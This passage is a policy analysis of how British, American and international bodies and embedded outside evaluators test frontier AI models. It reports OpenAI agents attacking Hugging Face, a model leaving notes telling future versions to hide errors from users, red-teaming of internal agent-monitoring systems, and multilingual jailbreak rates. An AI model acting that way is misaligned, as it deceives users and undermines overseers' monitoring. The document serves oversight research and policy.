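Government evaluators can use intelligence about who might misuse a model and how. AISI argues that detailed work on threats often requires highly sensitive information, which a private laboratory would struggle to get. AISI has also worked with government security experts to protect its own systems. It cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending against cyberattacks, so it has a direct way to warn the people who need to know.

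AISI doesn't depend on fees from developers, and it reported unfavourable results on Astra. Public funding also lets it keep the same tests running for years, which a coalition formed for a single model could not do. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

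Such comparisons are useful only for a limited time, though. The newer Mythos checkpoint finished both of AISI's ranges, so AISI needs harder ones with active defences to tell the next models apart.

Ministers also argue more broadly that the state needs its own experts. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release, presents AISI as a way to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". This is a good reason to have the institute even if it never changes how a model is released, because officials also have to prepare hospitals, banks and the police for models that others choose to sell.

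### The objections

AISI depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Kelly reported that it would not get to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models. Whether or not the companies eventually relented, this shows that its access is insecure. An evaluator that can lose its access may also soften its criticism without being asked, though the Astra findings suggest that AISI will still publish criticism. AISI's supporters can reply that developers have reasons to cooperate, since they get skilled testing for free and can say that outsiders have scrutinized their models. But these incentives are weakest when a test would matter most, because a developer is in a hurry or expects a bad result.

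Another worry is that a minister could move AISI's money or attention elsewhere without passing a law. AISI belongs to a department, DSIT, whose job includes promoting the industry. DSIT runs a Sovereign AI Unit backed by up to £500 million, is designating "AI Growth Zones", and lists growth and prosperity as the first of its four priorities. It rewrote those priorities in December 2025 after a change of minister, and the one on trustworthy technology now emphasises children's safety online. None of this is evidence that a minister has altered a test result. AISI points to "long-term resourcing commitments", which offer some protection, but a later government could abandon them.

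Both problems arise partly because AISI has no statutory basis. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a single AI regulator. A regulator with legal powers could require access to a model and act on the test results. It is harder to decide whether AISI should become that regulator or remain a separate evaluator.

The best reason to keep evaluation separate from regulation is candour. AISI's method depends on developers handing over models without safeguards, sharing internal results and explaining how to get the most out of a system. Companies would probably be more guarded with an official who could fine them or block a launch, and their lawyers would want to approve every conversation. AISI also said in 2024 that the science was too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe. A regulator has to reach decisions anyway.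 Once it has approved a model, it has a reason to defend that approval against new evidence, while a separate evaluator can more easily admit that its last test missed something.

Separation has drawbacks too. Few people can do this work, and two public bodies would compete for them. A regulator without its own testers might not understand the evidence. An evaluator without a regulator, which is what Britain has now, can find a serious danger and have nobody to act on it.

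One solution would be a law that lets the regulator require access and restrict a release, while AISI runs the tests and reports what it finds. AISI would no longer depend on goodwill for access, and it would not have to judge its own work. But developers would be less candid with AISI, knowing that what they said could reach the regulator. The law could limit this by letting AISI keep technical conversations confidential and pass on only its test results and any serious danger. This looks better than the present arrangement, at least for the most capable models, because AISI can lose voluntary access just when it needs it.

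## The United States: testing split between a standards agency and security agencies

In the United States, several agencies split the work that Britain gives to AISI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests models whose developers agree to testing. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, has been responsible for deciding which models are capable enough for a special government review. But when the government delayed releases in 2026, White House advisers and cabinet members seem to have had more influence than CAISI's testers.

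### CAISI and its agreements with developers

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and left out other frontier developers.

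CAISI partly filled the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. That total may include tests done after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI tested a model early enough to affect its launch.

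Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which capability tests require. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. CAISI can therefore consult a weapons expert with a security clearance, without employing one, on whether a model's answer would help an attacker.

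CAISI's formal mandate extends beyond testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's web page under its latest name, puts it in charge of "unclassified evaluations" of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also has to assess foreign models, look for hidden backdoors in them, help industry write voluntary standards, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. This last task fits badly with the others, because an office that argues abroad for lighter rules on American models has a reason to keep quiet about a finding that supports stricter ones.

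Congress gave CAISI only $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total at about $15 million by including part of a loan from a government technology fund. Even by that count, AISI has almost six times as much money, and it has more than three times as many staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it is hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry, and suggested bringing them in for limited "tours of duty". That might help with hiring, but testers who soon leave would take their knowledge of earlier rounds of testing with them.

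CAISI still has a good technical reputation. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Its results are harder to judge. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings privately or in classified form.

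### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, but Section 3, on testing before release, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for developers. Commerce, acting through NIST, was only one of the parties they had to consult.

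Under section 3(a), the agencies must build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. As with any held-out test, secrecy makes the benchmark harder to train for, and it also keeps attackers from learning which skills worry the agency. However, developers may find it hard to predict whether their next model will be covered. The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so if the NSA applied only that test, a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would not be covered.

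The agencies must maintain the benchmark, but section 3 of the order gives them no power to demand a model. If a developer refuses to provide one before release, the NSA may have to wait until the model is on sale. Breaking Defense (2026) interprets the order as leaving developers no way to opt out of the NSA's oversight, but that is too strong for unreleased models.

Under the voluntary process in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The partners might include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have it.

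Thirty days is much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, and it contains about 21 working days, just enough to meet the European guideline. But 30 days is the maximum, and the order allows a developer to offer only three.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so developers do not need NSA approval to launch. It does not limit the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls, and those powers turned out to matter more.

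### What the agencies had delivered by late 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Fortune, 2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also lists Google among the participants. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

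The public has not seen what they agreed to. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration had no duty to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

The known details come from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though the framework defines neither term clearly. This sounds broader than the cyber threshold in the order. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Various officials, rather than one agency, would carry out the review, so it may be hard to tell who is responsible for a finding or who will remember it when the next model arrives.

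The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, though the leaked wording is too brief to settle the question. If she is right, the review would restrict a company's internal use of a model before release, which most proposals for pre-deployment evaluation don't address.

Officials asked for models as close to release as possible. This avoids testing a checkpoint that differs from the final product, but leaves little time to fix problems. A developer that learns of a serious weakness at this stage has already planned its launch, and may prefer to add a filter rather than retrain the model.

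The framework leaves out open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nolan notes that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though their developers were unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review anyway. The gap is more serious for American open models. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards, but it cannot recall an open one, so testing before release is more valuable for open models. Some companies that work with open models also worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

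None of these accounts names a model that has gone through the 30-day review, so it is unclear whether any of the companies that accepted the framework in August has used it.

### Two interventions in which the testers had little influence

By July 2026 the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took the models offline, and the administration had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. No comparable intervention is known in Britain.

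CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed CAISI's director, Chris Fall, on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

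The episode suggests that the American government has the authority AISI lacks but has not tied it to any test, though outsiders cannot rule out that CAISI's results persuaded someone in private. A developer cannot tell which result would lead to a suspension or end one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply. Developers might cooperate for fear of worse treatment, or they might hold back evidence that officials could use to block a model.

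### Commerce, the NSA or Energy

Three departments have a plausible claim to host the tests, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

| Host | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through CAISI | Work on standards, agreements with developers, a civilian staff who can publish | Money, a legal basis, power over other agencies |
| Defense, through the NSA | Knowledge of how attackers work, secure facilities, the decision on which models are covered | Openness, an outside check on its judgments, a mandate in the order beyond cyber |
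| Energy and its national laboratories | National security expertise, supercomputers, experience with secret work | A role in section 3, an established programme of testing for developers |

The dispute between Commerce and the security officials became public within days of the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI supported CAISI and called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI knows CAISI's work well, but it has an interest in keeping an evaluator that cannot block its products.

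CAISI's main advantage over the NSA is that it can share its findings with the public and other researchers, which matters for shared evaluation because a hospital or a foreign institute cannot use a classified result. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership, argues that this oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA is better placed to judge whether a cyber skill is dangerous, since it knows what real attackers can already do. A sensible division would let the NSA supply secret tests and advice on threats while CAISI deals with developers and publishes what it safely can. The TRAINS Taskforce already makes some of this possible, but under the order the NSA makes the final decision on coverage.

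Some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the Defense Department or the State Department. According to Transformer, they worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Energy runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has long experience doing secret research with large computers. But it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which ties it to the industry.

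A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, gave Energy a limited role without moving CAISI. It directs the energy and defence secretaries and the heads of the intelligence agencies to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI, which the Congressional Research Service notes could include joint testing. For now, using Energy's specialists this way looks better than moving the whole office. A move would disrupt a small team and its agreements with developers, and Transformer did not expect one soon.

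### How stable the host is

CAISI is a standing institution, but it has not been very stable. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the AI Safety Institute its current name, CAISI, and a stronger emphasis on innovation. According to MeriTalk, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The institute kept its job of evaluating models and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

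The trouble in 2026 was more serious. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down the announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reportedly on White House instructions. This removed the public record of the agreements but did not necessarily end them.

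The order to stop publishing followed in June. NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released on 16 June, so the order did not stop all publication. But the public could no longer rely on CAISI to report on American models. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped. Fall resigned after a few months as director, and the head of NIST became acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

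On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy through a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton must maintain American leadership in the technology, which could conflict with a test result that supports delay.

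Control of CAISI was moving towards the White House at the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISI officials would go to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the office about six months earlier, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce for the officials' move. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, by November, White House officials had asked CAISI staff to report to them informally.

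Supporters of the change argue that staff closer to the president might get more attention and money. This is reasonable after the Mythos episode, because good tests are of little use if nobody consults them. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but the halt to publication shows that officials outside CAISI can decide whether results are published.

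None of these changes required a vote in Congress, because no statute defines CAISI's duties. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to put the office into law with $20 million a year, though he thinks it will need closer to $100 million. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. The bill would make the office harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But a legal basis alone would not stop a president from dismissing the director or holding back a report. Congress would also have to protect the director's term and the right to publish.

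CAISI's technical work has been steadier than its leadership. Two people familiar with the office told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models much as it had since the Biden administration. This is some evidence that a standing team can outlast political upheaval, although the Associated Press reports departures.

### The case for a voluntary scheme and the proposals to change it

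The administration argues that America leads in AI because its companies are talented and the government has refused to burden them with rules. It presents cooperation with industry as the way to deploy the best and most secure technology quickly, including for defence against cyberattacks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, has warned that an overzealous testing process would slow deployment whichever agency ran it. Delay can also reduce safety if it keeps a model from people who would use it to repair their networks.

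A voluntary scheme is also quicker to set up. Agencies produced the framework in two months, and at least five developers had already signed agreements with CAISI though no law required it. But the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that the order came with no new money, and that storing details of many advanced models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

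People who otherwise disagree about regulation have criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objects that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, fears that officials could run an arbitrary licensing regime in secret. Publishing the framework would partly address both complaints without revealing the classified tests.

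Others doubt that the government has decided what its testers should do. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role they have when the administration also encourages companies to police themselves and hire outside evaluators. The voluntary White House Accord, for example, commits signatories to hiring an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. One draft bill would settle the testers' role by having CAISI license private verifiers.

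The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA. It objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which are nonprofits that work under long-term government contracts. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity staff, and because their outside work is restricted, they do not rely on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

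This would give the government more testers without exposing them to commercial pressure. It would do less to check the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors these centres. The extra step would also take time from a review that lasts at most 30 days. The proposal would also have NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that a hospital or a power company could find out whether it qualifies for early access and challenge a refusal.

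## Joint tests by a network of national institutes

The British and American institutes also belong to a network of ten government bodies that test AI models together. The other members are from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network has published three joint exercises, and none is known to have included an unreleased model. The exercises are more useful as evidence of why testers in different countries get different results from the same test.

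The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has no budget or laboratory of its own and no right to access developers' models. In each exercise, a few members ran the models on their own systems and others contributed translations, test questions or analysis.

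The network was still active in 2026. In July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reported that members had met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which examined each member's part in the joint exercises, found no exercises published after July 2025.

### Maths, languages and agents

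The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024, and their technical staff met every week. They tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on school maths problems and reading comprehension. The American team also tested it in 14 languages, and it did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the pilot was meant to compare methods, so it did not matter that the maths problems were probably too easy for current models.

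The next exercise tested whether models' safeguards work outside English, while a cybersecurity exercise ran in parallel. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which members presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy, then graded the answers in languages their staff knew.

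The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026), states that on average 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most other languages scored slightly lower than English. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different set-ups.

In July 2025 nine members, not including the United States, published tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and France and South Korea ran their own variations. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and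 23% for the other. An agent could fail by refusing or botching a harmless task, so not every failure was harmful.

The UK led separate cyber tests of two openly released models, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The models attempted 119 capture-the-flag tasks from two public collections, ten times each. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results.

All the models in the first two exercises were open. Singapore tested only one closed model as an agent, and information about that model's language support had been published, which suggests that it was already on sale. The results therefore came too late to inform a first release, and the organisers treated them as secondary to the lessons about method. They also withheld which model had received which score, so a hospital choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 could not learn from the report which was safer.

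### Why the same test gives different scores

In the pilot, Llama scored 96.4% on maths problems in the American institute's test and 89.9% in Singapore's, although the problems should have been easy to mark consistently. All three institutes showed Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples.

Scoring software has to find the final number in several lines of working, and it can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected form. A length limit can also cut the model off before it reaches the answer. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in both settings. After they aligned the settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the UK's was 94.8%.

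Debugging could not remove the differences on the reading test, because the teams had chosen to give the model different amounts of help. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's, which both used basic instructions. The higher score is more relevant for a dangerous ability, since a determined attacker would also work on the instructions. The lower scores may be closer to what a casual user would get.

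Translation introduces errors that are harder to see. In the agent tests, one model's pass rate on tasks involving sensitive information was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers doubted that the model was safer in Farsi. They thought it was worse at following the harmful instructions hidden in its files, and they noticed that translated tools often failed to run. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

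Even a perfect translation may not test the same thing in another country. One prompt in the multilingual exercise concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so there was no violation there for the model to refuse.

Grading was also a problem. To save labour, the institutes had another model grade the answers and then checked its grades by hand. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts put to both models, human graders found 111 answers unacceptable, and the automatic grader had passed 59 of them. It never failed an answer that people accepted. The Japanese team thought automatic grading showed promise for screening, but wrong passes are the most serious errors in a screening test. The human graders could also see the automatic grades, which may have made the two agree more often.

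The table shows other differences that came up in the agent exercise and what a common protocol could do about them.

| Source of difference | What the testers found | What a protocol can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Computing allowance | Doubling it in the cyber tests barely raised the success rate | An allowance beyond which the model stops improving |
| Number of attempts | On the easier set of cyber tasks, about half the tasks succeeded on some of the ten attempts and failed on others | How many attempts to make, and whether one success is enough |
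| Temperature (how random the model's answers are) | Raising it hurt one model and hardly affected the other | A short trial to find a suitable setting for each model |
| Test environment | One task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail | A check that every task can be completed |
| Translation of tools | Some names changed in the task but not in the tool it relied on | Which text to translate, and review by a native speaker |
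| Grading | Human and automatic graders disagreed on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the language and the grader | Written criteria and human checks |

A protocol therefore has to do more than give every model identical settings. If one model works best at a low temperature and another at a high one, using the same temperature for both favours one of them. Seah and colleagues recommend tuning these settings for each model before the full test, so the institutes must agree on how much effort to put into it.

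A protocol can also go out of date. A computing allowance that was ample for the 2025 models would be too small for one like Claude Mythos Preview, whose performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit.

Graders will still disagree sometimes, whatever the protocol. When a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the French grader thought they were detailed enough to act on and the English grader did not. Clearer criteria would help, but someone would still have to decide how much detail is too much.

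### A temporary coalition with permanent members

The network forms a new coalition for each exercise, but its members keep their staff and software in between. Australia could draw on researchers from CSIRO, its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The 2025 cyber tests used software that CAISI had written, though the United States did not take part. The organisers also applied lessons from the multilingual exercise, after which they added a second automatic grader and kept its verdicts from the human graders.

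Members can also continue the work in smaller groups, which have fewer methods to reconcile than a group of nine. The agent exercise had shown that agents sometimes mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, and Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a joint evaluation to investigate this.

However, the network has not used this continuity to track changes in models over time. It changed the models and tests between exercises, so it can't say whether safeguards in Japanese improved between February and July 2025. AISI's repeated tests of Mythos Preview, by contrast, did show a change.

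Language coverage is the strongest reason for the institutes to work together. When Japan ran its own tests, attempts to get one model to follow forbidden instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A British or American team testing only in English would have missed most of that weakness. Sharing the work also made the agent exercise feasible, since members had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools.

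Newer agents still do worse outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) tested seven agents in ten other languages and found gaps of 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points, which did not close in larger models. The study measured ability rather than safety, but the Canadian results suggest that the two are hard to separate. It also slightly weakens the argument for a network, because a team entirely from Meta covered the ten languages with machine translation and some expert checking, which shows that a single well-funded organisation can do part of this job.

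Members do not share the work equally. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise, while no run by Kenya or Canada is documented. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the division, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had staff who could notice the errors in Kiswahili, but it had little control over the graders. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member.

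Splitting the analysis also makes mistakes harder to catch. In the report on agents, one model's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French section. The cyber analysis finds that higher temperatures hurt Model E, but the summary of the same tests attributes this effect to Model F.

### Taking an unreleased model across borders

These exercises were easy to arrange because they used open models, which each institute could download without asking the developer. Developers also couldn't withdraw access over an unwelcome result. To test an unreleased model, each institute would need its own agreement with the developer, as AISI and CAISI have. A developer that trusts the British government with a model that has no safeguards may not trust nine others, and each extra site is another place from which the model could be stolen. Export controls, which the United States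 used against Anthropic's models in 2026, could also prevent an American developer from giving foreign institutes access.

Governments also have tests they want to keep secret. The joint exercises relied mainly on public tests. If the network used held-out tests instead, translators and graders in several countries would have to see them. The NSA's classified benchmark is an extreme case, but any institute would hesitate to circulate questions about biological weapons.

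Secrecy would also make it harder to find out why two institutes disagreed. The pilot teams solved their maths problem by exchanging code and full transcripts. If the model were unreleased and the test secret, the transcripts would reveal something about both, and the institutes might have to publish conflicting scores they couldn't explain.

To get round this, a single institute could run the model, much as Singapore did, while the others supply questions and grade the answers. Only one government would then need access to the model. But Adan and colleagues criticise this division of labour because the other members depend on the lead institute and cannot repeat the test. They want every participant to have direct access to the model and to lead part of the work. A network could meet some of these demands by giving each member control over the questions and published findings for its own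 languages, without giving all of them the model. A member that doubted a result would still have to ask the lead institute to run the test again.

Even then, time would be a problem. The agent exercise produced about 2,800 records of agents at work, which people had to check in nine languages. Members could translate the tasks before a model arrived, as AISI prepares tests in advance, but they could grade the answers only after running the model. Outside evaluators often get a week or less before a launch, so the network would probably have to limit itself to a small set of tasks in a few languages.

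## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators who get a week with a model before its launch often start after the developer's staff and their AI agents have begun using it. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before they are released to the public, so pre-deployment testing is not enough to manage the risk. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company and can study a model and the systems around it during training.

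### The case against waiting for the finished model

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026, the company took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. Testing only the finished model would have been too late to prevent the attack. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for testing earlier than for placing outsiders inside the company. OpenAI has given outside teams early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 those teams looked at scheming, hacking and long autonomous tasks. A team with the right checkpoint in June might have noticed that the model was willing to attack outside systems, but it could not have tested OpenAI's own monitoring.

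Apollo Research argues that evaluation awareness is another reason for deeper access, since training records may show what a model hides when it recognises a test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts one example published by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who saw only the final model's answers might never have suspected this.

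Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills, which do little to help a company sell its products. One outside group could therefore build those skills and use them at several developers. It could also read sensitive records and publish only its conclusion. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the argument, and it admits that the arrangement does not work economically if only one company takes part.

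Charnock and colleagues also argue that working on site can be more secure than a remote connection, because evaluators who use the company's premises and machines don't need to take anything away. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The drawback is that evaluators on site see more than their work requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before they join a competitor. They also propose standard contracts and a dedicated contact person at each company, because these arrangements take up employees' time.

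### The first exercises, in spring and summer 2026

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and flags harmful actions. The exercise revealed several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

OpenAI hosted two exercises that summer, with different staff. In the better-known one, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days studying how the agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had originally allowed two days, then invited them back twice. They could not question the model involved or view the relevant infrastructure data directly. The three also had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis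 to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, Mother Jones reported.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. It opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI changed the document's structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers maintained that their main conclusions had survived, but the company under investigation still influenced how readers would understand the findings.

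The other exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August and resembled the one at Anthropic. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI laptops and other devices never left the building. The researchers again found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

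OpenAI received a 61-page report on this exercise, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose whether it had done so. The summary described the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so the information was at least three months old when it was published.

The two monitoring exercises took about nine person-weeks in total and found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies, so they seem worth the effort. But they covered only a narrow range of internal activity, and an agent might rarely exploit a flaw that a skilled person finds by searching for it.

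### From the September pledges to contracts

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed embedded evaluators as the first step because they could verify that a company follows its stated safety practices, and he said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expressed general support, though Nadella cautioned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said responsibility lies with each company, which should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe.

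Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty would attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, though it said that in the long term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Faculty's staff would be able to observe models during training and speak directly to employees, but that the details were still "being worked out".

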